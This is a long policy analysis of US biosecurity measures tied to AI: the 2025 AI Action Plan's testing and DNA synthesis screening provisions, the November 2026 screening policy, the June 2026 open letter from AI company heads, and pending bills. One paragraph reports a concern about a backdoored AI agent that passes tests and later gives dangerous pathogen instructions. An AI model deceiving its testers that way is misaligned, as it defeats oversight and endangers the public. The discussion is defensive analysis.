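3. Agencies, including NIST, CAISI and the Departments of Energy and Defense, should make it a priority to recruit leading AI researchers.
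4. CAISI and its partners should build and maintain the national security evaluations that the biosecurity section repeats.

The words "in partnership" keep the first action voluntary. The White House did not propose requiring companies to submit models, setting a standard that models must meet, or creating a power to delay releases. The companies had not requested that power in March either.

A separate section on an "evaluations ecosystem" supports the same work. It recommends research into how to measure AI models, meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to compare methods, and guidelines that agencies can use for their own tests. The Action Plan also says regulators should "over time" explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. This is the closest the plan comes to giving tests legal weight, and it concerns industries that already have a regulator.

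### Money

Neither the "Invest in Biosecurity" section nor the section on frontier testing specifies an amount of funding. The White House can propose spending, but Congress has to appropriate it. EO 14292 also depends on Congress for funding, since its implementation is "subject to the availability of appropriations".

The actions would still cost money. Officials who enforce the rule on grant holders need salaries, and CAISI needs biologists as well as AI researchers. Hopkins thought the database for split orders would probably require funding from Congress.

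The Action Plan went further in promising investment in using AI to advance biology. It recommended automated, cloud-accessible laboratories for biology and other sciences, and a programme to explore sequencing the genomes of life on federal lands, partly to train future biological models. It gave no sums for these either. It also set no security conditions for the laboratories, although the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for AI Policy had both asked for customer screening at cloud laboratories. Hopkins wanted the government to require checks on customers and samples, and a log of users and experiments, before it set up a national network.

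### The requests beside the plan

The table compares the March requests with EO 14292 and the plan. Each grade shows how far the plan met the request, not whether the request was the reason for the provision. A dash means no known request or provision on the subject.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Frontier Model Forum | Biosecurity organisations | EO 14292 | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
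| Government testing | Federal ability to test any powerful model: followed | Tests in return for legal protection: partly followed | Federal tests that allies would accept: partly followed | Expert tests of volunteered models: followed | Tests for mass-casualty biological abilities: partly followed | — | CAISI leads tests with developers |
| Keeping AISI | Preserve it: followed | "Reimagine" it: followed | — | — | Give it or an equivalent a biosecurity role: followed | — | CAISI has the leading role |
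| Threat intelligence | Channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies: partly followed | Classified intelligence for partner companies: partly followed | — | Sharing among security agencies: partly followed | — | — | Centre for sharing AI security threats; intelligence on foreign AI |
| Required testing | If evidence shows critical risks: not followed | Voluntary only: followed | Voluntary only: followed | Voluntary programmes: followed | Weapons safeguards as a condition of federal contracts: not followed | — | No duty for developers |
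| DNA screening | — | — | — | — | Keep and strengthen the 2024 Framework: followed | New Framework; condition on life-science funding | Condition on all federally funded research institutions |
| Customer verification | — | — | — | — | Keep it, with lighter checks for trusted buyers: partly followed | Not named separately | Named beside sequence screening |
| Supplier data sharing | — | — | — | — | Johns Hopkins, for the new Framework: partly followed | — | OSTP to convene sellers and officials |
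| Enforcement | — | — | — | — | Verify how well sellers screen: partly followed | Loss of funding; up to five years' ineligibility | Promised, but not specified |
| Biodefense funding | — | — | — | — | Investment in fast, adaptable defences: not followed | — | No sum or programme |
| Preemption | — | Override state rules for partner companies: partly followed | Override state laws on frontier models: partly followed | — | — | — | Less federal money for states with burdensome AI rules |

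The companies were most successful with their requests on testing. All four of Anthropic's have a counterpart in the plan: preserving CAISI, conducting national security evaluations, recruiting specialists, and providing classified computing, although the White House recommended the last for federal agencies in general rather than for tests of AI models. OpenAI and Google were slightly less successful because each had also asked for a benefit for developers. The White House accepted the voluntary tests but not OpenAI's request for legal protection or Google's proposal that allied countries accept one another's test results.

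Johns Hopkins's testing request gets a lower grade because it asked the government to start with AI capabilities that could cause a mass-casualty event. The Action Plan lists weapons among the risks but doesn't prioritize among them, so CAISI could spend its time on less important biological questions.

Anthropic (2025) asked for threat-intelligence channels modelled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies in critical industries exchange warnings. The plan includes a centre of this kind for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. It would share information about AI security threats among infrastructure sectors such as power and water, rather than give AI developers intelligence about groups that want biological weapons. The plan also recommends that the intelligence agencies work with CAISI and others to collect and distribute information on foreign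 frontier AI projects. These measures partly meet each request, but none is specific to biology.

The companies disagreed in March about mandatory testing, and the plan sides with OpenAI and Google. It neither adopts nor rules out Anthropic's proposal to make tests mandatory if there is evidence of critical risk. The plan does use government purchasing to influence AI developers, but not to obtain the weapons safeguards that Americans for Responsible Innovation had suggested. It recommends that agencies contract only with developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

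The grades for preemption depend on how much weight one gives to the plan's funding recommendations. The plan overrides no state law and says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that do not unduly restrict innovation. But it recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary AI funding, and limit that funding if the rules might make it less effective. It also asks the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules interfere with its work. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of comments on the plan, Vivek Chilukuri judged that the administration was seeking an effect similar to that of the moratorium Congress had just rejected. He thought the strength of the deterrent would depend on how broadly officials interpreted "AI-related" funding. Companies would still have to obey every state law in the meantime,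 so a grade of "followed" would be too generous.

The four rows on synthetic DNA are empty for the AI companies and their industry group. These provisions gave them no new obligation to worry about, because the screening duties do not necessarily fall on AI developers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* points out.

The biosecurity organisations got the substance of what they wanted on screening but few of their refinements. The White House did not adopt a fixed schedule for updates or lighter checks for trusted buyers. EBRC had asked for an agency to be assigned to study sequences that AI has designed or disguised. The plan mentions "new tools and infrastructure for more effective screening" but assigns no agency to this work. Johns Hopkins had asked for training that combines AI and biology, but the plan's section on infrastructure workers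 concentrates on trades such as electricians and ventilation technicians.

### Why resemblance does not establish influence

The pattern in the table is consistent with AI companies having supplied the testing provisions and biosecurity groups the screening provisions, but the government's own earlier documents explain most of it equally well.

The plan's recommendation on adversaries' AI systems is the clearest example. Lutnick's June statement listed assessments of "the adoption of foreign AI systems" and "the state of international AI competition", and both phrases recur in the plan, as does the concern about "malign foreign influence" arising from adversaries' systems. The drafters evidently worked from the Commerce Department's text or from a common source inside the government. OpenAI had also proposed comparing American and foreign systems and checking foreign models for back doors,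 but comparing only its submission with the plan would overstate how directly its request reached the plan.

Government testing also predated the consultation, so the companies were asking the new administration to keep an existing practice. AISI had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, and Hopkins found a provision similar to the plan's in the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum on AI.

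The screening provisions have even clearer precedents in federal policy. Biden made federal funding conditional on screening in 2023, Trump did so again in May 2025, and the plan's first biosecurity action repeats the condition. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* treats both presidents' orders and the plan as signs of bipartisan support. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, the plan was written by the OSTP director Michael Kratsios, the AI adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio as national security adviser. EO 14292 had already assigned work on screening to two of their offices, making the OSTP director responsible for the new Framework and telling him to coordinate with the national security adviser.

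Others had also pressed for gene synthesis screening. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) traces the idea of mandatory screening standards to the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, a bill associated with Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Edward Markey. It also cites the final report of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Officials could therefore have thought to include screening in the plan without the public comments.

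The government could reuse any submission without attribution, so the lack of a citation in the plan does not show whether a submission influenced it. Several organisations had also made the same requests.

Supplier data sharing is the provision most likely to reflect outside influence, because neither EO 14292 nor the June statement mentions it. Hopkins called it one of the centre's main recommendations for the new Framework, and Americans for Responsible Innovation warned about split orders that same month. But ASPR and OSTP had both suggested joint work on split orders before 2025. The similar language on enforcement is even weaker evidence of influence. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised self-attestation only two weeks before the plan, and EO 14292 had called for verifiable screening and penalties two months earlier.

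None of this rules out earlier influence. Trump signed EO 14292 seven weeks after the comments closed, and Lutnick made his announcement four weeks later, so officials could have read the submissions before either decision. Comparing the texts cannot show that they did. That would take drafts, meeting records or testimony from someone involved.

### Reactions in July 2025

Anthropic responded to the plan on the day it was published. The agreements it cited between the plan and its submission were mostly on energy and federal use of AI. On biology, it repeated its warning about models' improving abilities, praised CAISI's leading role in testing for them, and urged the administration to keep investing in the centre. It wanted the tests to focus on the "most unique and acute" national security risks, which is close to what Johns Hopkins had proposed.

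On AI safety, Anthropic mainly regretted that the plan lacked transparency rules requiring developers to publish their safety tests and capability assessments under a single national standard. It still opposed barring states from acting if the federal government failed to. Anthropic did not comment on DNA screening, the part of the plan that dealt most directly with the materials for a biological weapon.

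Hopkins welcomed all three biosecurity actions. She called the screening requirement one of the Johns Hopkins centre's main recommendations, but noted that its funding and enforcement elements mirrored EO 14292. Most of her guide covered what officials should do next. She repeated the centre's request to put pandemic-level risks first, and thought companies were already running too many costly tests for lesser risks.

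Hopkins's most useful criticism concerns which models CAISI would test. "Frontier" usually refers to large general-purpose systems, while models trained on biological data are much smaller. Evo 2, the largest biological model at the time, used about 2.25 × 10²⁴ computing operations in training. Hopkins argued that a few biological models could be as worrying as frontier systems because of the data they learn from. Such a model might help to design a pathogen that evades existing drugs and vaccines. She suggested that CAISI set criteria for choosing which biological models to test and offer the tests to their developers. The White House proposed nothing to replace the reporting duty that order 14110 had placed on those developers.

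She also raised the possibility that a hostile state could release an AI agent that behaved well in tests but later gave a scientist instructions for a dangerous pathogen instead of a harmless one. That threat is more speculative because the agent would have to deceive both the testers and a trained biologist, but it gives the plan's search for back doors in foreign models a biological purpose that the White House had not mentioned.

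Caleb Withers of CNAS said it had been unclear whether CAISI would survive the change of administration. He hoped the plan would help the center recruit staff and work with companies with more confidence. His colleague Sam Howell was glad to see biosecurity taken seriously but also wanted the government to monitor China's investment in AI and biotechnology, in case it led to new biological weapons.

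Commentators on AI safety had expected much less, and Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reported that the biosecurity section "caught a lot of people by surprise". Their surprise reflected the administration's rhetoric on AI more than its record on synthetic DNA, since the president had ordered a stricter screening rule eleven weeks earlier. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the plan "cautiously promising". Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, called it "at best a start" and regretted that it did not explicitly discuss losing control of AI systems. Transformer objected that an evaluations ecosystem helps only if companies evaluate their models, which they had no obligation to do. The free-market R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* called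 the plan an "important" blueprint.

Transformer also said that much of the plan's value would depend on how officials carried it out. For synthetic DNA, the first test was the new Framework, which Hopkins expected by 1 August 2025, nine days after the plan came out, but OSTP missed that deadline.

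## The delayed screening rule and the 2026 letter from AI company heads

The White House replaced the 2024 Framework on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline in EO 14292. By then the heads of several leading AI companies had asked Congress to go further and require every seller of synthetic DNA in the United States to screen its orders.

### Which rule applied before November 2026

For eighteen months after Trump signed EO 14292, federally funded laboratories could not easily tell which rule they had to follow. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* listed six duties under the Framework that applied from 26 April 2025 to companies supplying federally funded researchers. Trump ordered the Framework's replacement nine days later. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*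 described the administration as having "nixed" the Framework, while ASPR wrote only that agencies would revise or replace it. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether they had done so.

Some lawyers still expected the old timetable to apply. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) warned on 2 October that the federal standard would change on 13 October, when the 2024 Framework was due to tighten. Sellers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Officials had promised guidance before the deadline but had not issued it. If the tighter standard took effect, it lasted 23 days before the White House replaced the whole Framework.

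The Framework probably remained formally in effect until November, since an instruction to replace a document does not by itself cancel it. In practice, a laboratory's duty depended on its grant terms. The Department of Energy had been adding the purchasing condition to new life-science awards since late 2024, and laboratories that accepted these awards had to honour it unless the department changed it. A laboratory whose funder had never added the condition had little reason to change suppliers. Johns Hopkins had asked the White House in March 2025 to reaffirm the Framework because it foresaw this kind of hesitation.

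### What the November 2026 policy requires

The new document is the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also called NSTM-6. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through a partner, must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must:

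- put every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screener that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years, compared with three under the 2024 Framework.

NIST will write the standards for screening and customer verification, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also test screeners and suppliers by simulating attempts to evade their checks. EBRC and the Action Plan had both called for more than sellers' own attestations, and the policy as designed provides that.

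The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of an article in Science. The newspaper described the rule as the first to require federally funded researchers to use approved suppliers. That slightly overstates the change, because the 2024 Framework had already tied grants to suppliers that attested to screening.

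The policy is also stricter than the Framework about benchtop synthesizers. A machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out in the same Science article that this applies only to new machines. The government encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back older ones.

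The policy follows EO 14292 in its penalties and scope, so it covers recipients of life-science funding, a narrower group than the Action Plan's wording suggested. Agencies are meant to carry it out in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no detail on how to do this and no means of enforcing it.

The government will phase the policy in over 340 days, so it will take full effect only in October 2027. That timetable depends heavily on NIST, because suppliers cannot meet the screening condition until NIST has verified a screener for them to use. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy said it had a great deal to do in a short time and might not get the money. A federally funded laboratory therefore still has to check the terms of its own awards to learn what applies to it this year.

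### Data sharing and CAISI's evaluations

The Action Plan's second biosecurity action was data sharing among sellers, and the November policy partly serves the same purpose through reporting. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve, and NIST will standardise the timing and procedure.

Federal investigators could therefore notice that one customer had triggered alarms at two companies. They would be much less likely to notice a split order in which no single part looked suspicious, because nobody would have a reason to report the parts. Hopkins had proposed that a third party compare possible split orders across companies. NTI's account of the policy includes nothing equivalent, so reports to the government appear to have replaced the plan's second biosecurity action for now.

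Progress on the third action, CAISI's evaluations, is harder to measure because the published total of its assessments does not show how many tested whether models could help with biological weapons. Steph Guerra, a biologist by training, said in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she had recently built up the federal government's capacity at NIST to evaluate AI models for national security vulnerabilities. Given her background, that work likely included biology, but it is unclear whether CAISI has begun the regular, updated biological evaluations that the plan's wording implies.

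### OpenAI's priorities in October 2025

OSTP was nearly three months late with the replacement when Lehane (2025) wrote to its director on OpenAI's behalf on 27 October 2025. His main request was a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year. In the covering letter, he grouped OpenAI's proposals under manufacturing, energy regulation, the workforce and national security. He described the last as ensuring that frontier AI systems protect American interests, "including through federal agency adoption". He also praised the Action Plan for recognising the importance of chips, data, talent and energy.

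Neither the list nor the praise mentions biosecurity. A covering letter can leave out smaller requests, so the omission is evidence about OpenAI's priorities but does not prove that the company had no view on DNA orders. Johns Hopkins used its response to OSTP that month to press for the overdue Framework.

### The open letter of June 2026

The AI companies' leaders made their request to Congress on 3 June 2026, in an open letter titled "In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping". GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) identified the main organisers as IFP, the think tank that had counted the comments on the Action Plan, and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another policy group. In the letter, the leaders of rival firms asked legislators for the same binding rule, whereas earlier a company could have supported screening on its own in a blog post or technical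 report.

FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists all the signatories. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed as chief executives, and Alexandr Wang signed as Meta's chief AI officer. Their companies were five of the six members the Frontier Model Forum named in March 2025. Nobody signed for Amazon, the sixth, or for Elon Musk's xAI. The signatories gave their names and job titles, so the letter is a weaker commitment than a submission filed by a company.

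Several makers of synthetic DNA joined them:

- Emily Leproust, chief executive of Twist Bioscience, and three of her colleagues, including James Diggans, who chairs the board of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium;
- Jason Gammack, chief executive of Ansa Biotechnologies, and two of its founders;
- Sridhar Govindarajan, chief technology officer of ATUM;
- Jodi Barrientos, chief executive of Ribbon Bio;
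- Martin Madaus, interim president of Azenta Life Sciences.

The signatories also include directors or senior staff of groups that had asked for screening in March 2025, among them Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins, Christine Wormuth of NTI and Becky Mackelprang of EBRC. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, which develops open models, also signed. The organisers evidently looked for people who disagree about AI.

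The signatories asked legislators to require screening for orders of synthetic DNA and for the equipment that makes it. Sellers and equipment makers would check whether requests contained sequences of concern and verify that customers were legitimate before shipping. Sellers would also record orders and sequence data so that investigators could trace a threat that had passed screening, "including when individual sequences would not raise concern in isolation".

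That last phrase refers to split orders. Records would not stop a seller from shipping part of such an order, but an investigator with a suspect or a dangerous sample could use them to reconstruct what the person had bought. The signatories added that knowing orders can be traced deters misuse, which is plausible for someone who wants to avoid arrest.

The signatories wrote that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialties, but called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". That is a fair description, since a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND of a 2025 laboratory trial found that language models had frequently given novices incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The signatories thought that the knowledge barriers could still erode as models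 improved. They also argued that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", because scientists and governments had recognised the case for decades.

### The letter compared with the March 2025 submissions

| Subject | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, March 2025 | Open letter, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence screening | No request | Mandatory for sellers |
| Customer verification | No request | Mandatory before shipping |
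| Records of DNA orders | No request | Mandatory, including sequence data |
| Benchtop synthesizers | No request | Makers also have to screen |
| Government testing of AI models | Requested by all three | No request |
| State law | OpenAI and Google wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models | States should consider their own screening requirements |
| Biodefense funding | No request | No request |
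| Who would carry the main duty | Federal testers and developers that volunteered | DNA sellers and equipment makers |

The two sets of requests hardly overlap. In March 2025, the companies asked officials to examine their models, mostly on voluntary terms. In June 2026, their leaders asked for compulsory rules on a different industry. The Congressional Research Service noted that the letter's duties would fall on DNA synthesis companies, not on AI models or biological design tools. The AI companies therefore gave up nothing by signing, though this does not make the request insincere, since the DNA makers who would have to comply also signed.

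The most striking change is on state law. In its March submission, OpenAI had complained of a "patchwork" of state rules. The letter's signatories used the same word, but they wanted Congress to act that session and thought states should consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines. OpenAI and Google could consistently oppose a patchwork and support state requirements if states copied one common standard for DNA orders. But they had not proposed this approach for AI models, where states could also have adopted a shared standard while waiting for Congress.

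The letter also asked for more than the biosecurity organisations had in their Action Plan submissions, because a mandatory rule for sellers would cover purchases by private companies and by individuals using their own money.

The letter left out testing because it covered only one subject, so the omission does not show that the companies had changed their minds. Anthropic's policy framework from the same month covered both testing and screening. That September, OpenAI endorsed California's AB 1864, the kind of state action the letter had recommended.

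### The bills in Congress

The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, the oldest of the proposals, lapsed when the previous Congress ended in January 2025, so its supporters would have had to reintroduce it.

The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, H.R. 3029, would direct federal agencies to carry out measurement research that supports better technical standards for screening. Sellers could then test their software against reliable standards, which NIST will also need to run the November policy. The bill would impose no requirements on DNA sellers or customers, so companies could still choose not to screen.

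The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, comes closest to what the signatories requested. Its Senate sponsors are Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. ChinaTalk says it would force the Commerce Department and OSTP to act on screening, and describes a House bill from the Republican August Pfluger and the Democrat Chrissy Houlahan as narrower. NTI pairs S. 3741 with a bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, apparently the same one. The bills are meant to extend the screening duty beyond grant holders, so that it applies no matter who pays for the DNA.

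Congress had enacted none of these bills by 12 November 2026, when NTI urged sponsors and committee leaders to merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. NTI wanted the combined bill to cover every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whether or not the buyer receives federal funding, and to include sales to foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have to issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years. NIST would test screeners, including against AI-designed sequences.

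NTI aimed for passage early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The signatories of the June letter had asked Congress to act in the current session, and bills not passed by its end will lapse. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) listed congressional gridlock among the main obstacles, even though screening has support from both parties and from industry.

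Executive policy is weaker than a law. A later president can revise NSTM-6, as Trump did with Biden's Framework, and agencies must review it at least every four years. The eighteen months of uncertainty after May 2025 are a good argument for legislation, whatever one thinks of either president's version of the rule.

### Evasion and the limits of screening software

Some supporters of screening have doubted how well it will work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who signed the June letter, welcomed the November policy as a start that would make misuse harder. But he warned that its length threshold leaves the shortest pieces unscreened and that a determined person could still divide an order among suppliers. He also regretted that the policy covers only federally funded researchers, and hoped it would push companies to screen everyone. Gronvall objected more broadly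 that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering DNA made from scratch, and that screening does nothing about those methods.

AI adds the problem of disguised sequences, which EBRC had raised in March 2025. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* described an October 2025 study in Science that found a flaw in suppliers' screening software. In computer-based tests, some AI-redesigned protein sequences could evade the software. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the study was published.

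The study supports both sides of the argument. It confirmed that AI can exploit a weakness in comparing orders with known sequences, but the response showed that companies can repair such a weakness quickly when researchers report it to them first. A policy that required only an attestation would have given sellers no particular reason to install the fix, whereas regular tests by NIST should reveal which sellers had not installed it.

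The usual reply to these objections is that screening is one layer among several. Gronvall considers screening necessary, but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks too. The June letter made no such request. Another reply is that screening can act as a deterrent. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of providers of synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. It also wants policies and disclosures to keep bad actors unsure which companies might let an order through.

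That uncertainty will be difficult to keep. Grant holders have to know which suppliers are certified, so other people will probably be able to find out, and a supplier missing from the list may attract customers who want to avoid screening. ChinaTalk argues that a single poorly regulated supplier can undermine the whole system, so meeting the 80% goal would not answer its objection. The disagreement is partly about which kind of attacker to plan for. Partial coverage should stop careless or impatient people, but it offers less protection against someone willing to look for the weakest company.

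### Cost

Under the November policy, suppliers have to pay for verified screening, customer checks and eight years of records. Esvelt expects much more work for universities' biosafety officers, and NIST has new duties without enough funding. According to the Hindustan Times article, maintenance will be a continuing cost, since someone must pay for software updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers use them.

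The signatories of the June letter answered that screening is "one of the best understood and least disruptive biosecurity measures available" and that many of the largest companies already do it. The support of Twist and the other DNA makers gives this claim some weight because they know their own costs, but it is weaker evidence about the costs for small sellers. A large company that already screens would also benefit from a law that imposed the same expense on cheaper rivals, and the November policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards.

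Hopkins identified the related danger of regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. This is a reason to have NIST, rather than the largest sellers, set the tests, and to watch the prices laboratories pay and their delivery times. Monrad and his colleagues include low cost and little friction for legitimate customers among their 2030 goals, alongside targets for coverage and accuracy. Neither the June letter nor NTI's case for legislation estimates the cost of universal screening.

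### Foreign suppliers

An American rule cannot directly bind a company that makes and sells DNA abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers. It argues that if customers could send their orders to a more permissive country, an American law would reduce the risk without eliminating it. The 34% figure is a share of companies and does not show how much DNA they sell or how many already screen, so it is a rough guide to the size of the gap.

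Hopkins has suggested that access to the American market could spread screening without a treaty. Foreign companies selling to American grant holders will have to become Adherent Suppliers under the November policy, and a law covering all sales in the United States would extend that pressure to companies selling to private American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own initiatives. Hopkins recommends aligning American rules with international standards, which would spare companies from building a separate system for each market.

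Market access has little effect on a supplier that sells only within its own region. ChinaTalk therefore proposes that the United States and China discuss screening in their AI talks. It considers the subject narrow and relatively easy to verify, and expects little resistance from AI developers because the burden falls on DNA providers. Whether Chinese providers would accept that burden depends partly on price. The Hindustan Times article proposes that India maintain screening systems as an affordable service for laboratories in India and in poorer countries. This could help with the cost, but governments would still need to make companies use the service.

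## Why biosecurity kept its place in a deregulatory plan

The administration missed its deadline for replacing the 2024 Framework but never abandoned the rule, even though much of the Action Plan is about removing burdens. In the plan, the White House wrote that order 14110 had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and told agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. But it kept the condition on buying synthetic DNA, which Biden had introduced through that same order, and promised to enforce it more strictly.

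The best-documented reason is EO 14292, in which Trump told officials to tighten screening before the plan came out. He did so because of a dispute about laboratory research that did not involve AI. The other explanations, which rely more on inference, help show why the drafters repeated the requirement in an AI plan and why it survived when other measures lapsed.

Several of these explanations can be tested against dates. One of the most useful dates comes from Dean Ball, the OSTP adviser who drafted most of the plan and left the White House in August 2025. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview from soon after he left, he recalled that by late April the draft was about 75% similar to the published version. He spent the next two and a half months settling the wording with agencies and winning over their leaders.

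| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI warns that its models are close to helping novices make known biological threats |
| 6 March | Anthropic cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet's biological abilities in its submission |
| April | OpenAI repeats its warning for the models o3 and o4-mini |
| Late April | Ball's draft is about 75% similar to the final plan |
| 5 May | Trump signs EO 14292 |
| 22 May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards |
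| Late May | The National Security Council reorganises, and much of its technology work passes to OSTP |
| 17 July | OpenAI gives ChatGPT agent its "High" rating for biological risk |
| 23 July | The White House publishes the Action Plan |

Ball's 75% figure is for the whole document, so the biosecurity section could have been in the April draft or part of the quarter that changed.

### A national security problem

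The administration disliked much of what its predecessor had called AI safety, but it took the risk of weapons seriously. The plan's structure reflects this. "Invest in Biosecurity" is the last heading in the part on international diplomacy and security, after export controls on chips and the testing of frontier models. Research on controlling AI systems, which many people would consider the core of AI safety, is in the part on innovation.

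Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed the plan's introduction, and one of its three principles is that the country must keep its advanced technologies from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors". This clearly covers a terrorist who orders the DNA of a virus, but not misinformation or climate change. The White House told NIST to remove references to both of those topics from its guidance on managing AI risks.

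Trump had also treated biology as a security matter before the debate over AI chatbots began. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) quotes his first administration's 2018 National Biodefense Strategy, which ranked biological threats among the most serious facing the country and promised measures to "impede misuse of life sciences". The White House therefore had a Republican precedent for keeping DNA screening.

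The AI companies had also used national security language in March. Anthropic proposed "national security testing", and OpenAI and Google mentioned CBRN weapons when discussing what federal security experts could contribute. The law firm Steptoe expected the national security approach to extend beyond biology. Its *National Security and the AI Action Plan* predicted at least some new national security regulations, which might address several safety issues "from a national security lens".

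The classification of biosecurity as national security is on record, but its effect on the drafters is an inference. The classification explains how a deregulatory White House could include biosecurity without contradicting itself. It explains the choice of DNA orders less well, because the section would still have counted as national security if the drafters had dealt with biological weapons entirely through government tests of AI models, as the companies had proposed. They may also have chosen the label after deciding to keep the policy.

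### The dispute over COVID-19 and gain-of-function research

Trump has long argued that COVID-19 escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, and this belief shaped EO 14292. At the start of the order, the White House accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight and approving federal money for life-science research in China through the National Institutes of Health. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), went further by naming the Wuhan institute and the EcoHealth Alliance, an American research organisation, and stating that laboratory incidents had "likely caused" both COVID-19 and the Russian flu of 1977.

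The case for screening DNA orders does not depend on the origin of COVID-19, which remains in dispute. Fierce Biotech rejected the order's rationale in its headline, *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University microbiologist who supports the theory, defended the order in FOX 5 Atlanta's *What does 'gain of function' mean in science?*, arguing that accidental or deliberate release of pathogens from such research can cause pandemics.

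The order's definition of gain-of-function research connects the dispute about laboratories to the rule about mail-order DNA. The definition covers seven outcomes. Most involve making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, but the last is recreating an agent that has been eradicated or has died out, which researchers can do with synthetic DNA. CSIS describes how two Canadian scientists working on vaccines and cancer treatments rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus in 2017 for about $100,000, using fragments they had ordered from a commercial company. Their success alarmed people who worried that a small team could bring back smallpox, a close relative of horsepox, the same way. People who distrust virologists' laboratory work therefore have a reason to want checks on the DNA that virologists order.

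The wording of the two documents links them more closely. The White House fact sheet grouped the 2024 Framework with Biden's policy on risky pathogen research as "inadequate policies that rely on self-reporting". Eleven weeks later, the Action Plan called for enforcement of screening "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Americans for Responsible Innovation had made a similar complaint earlier in July, but the administration had already taken that view in the May fact sheet, which does not mention AI.

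This explanation has the best support, because the order shows that the White House would have tightened screening even without an AI plan. The explanation has two gaps. The order does not explain why the drafters repeated its requirement in the plan, since it would have applied to grant holders anyway. Most of the plan's text also existed before Trump signed the order. Officials at OSTP probably knew what the draft order said, since it told their director to rewrite the Framework, but that is an inference from how the White House normally works.

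### Who bears the cost

The plan cuts regulation to help companies that develop and use AI, and DNA screening costs them nothing, so the White House could keep the screening rule without breaking its promise to the industry.

Order 14110 allows a rough test of this idea because it contained two measures against AI-assisted biological attacks: the reporting duty for developers of biological models and the condition on grant holders' DNA purchases. Trump revoked both in January 2025 and brought back only the second, which AI developers did not have to obey.

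The lapsed duty concerned a real weakness. CSIS noted that the developers of Evo, an AI model trained on genomes, had excluded harmful viral data from its training, but that users could undo this by retraining the model on that data. According to Transformer, only 3% of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025. Researchers at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience classed 13 such tools as high-risk and needing immediate action, eight of which were open-source.

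However, the gain-of-function dispute gave Trump a separate reason to restore the rule on DNA purchases but no reason to restore the one on AI models, so either explanation would produce the same result.

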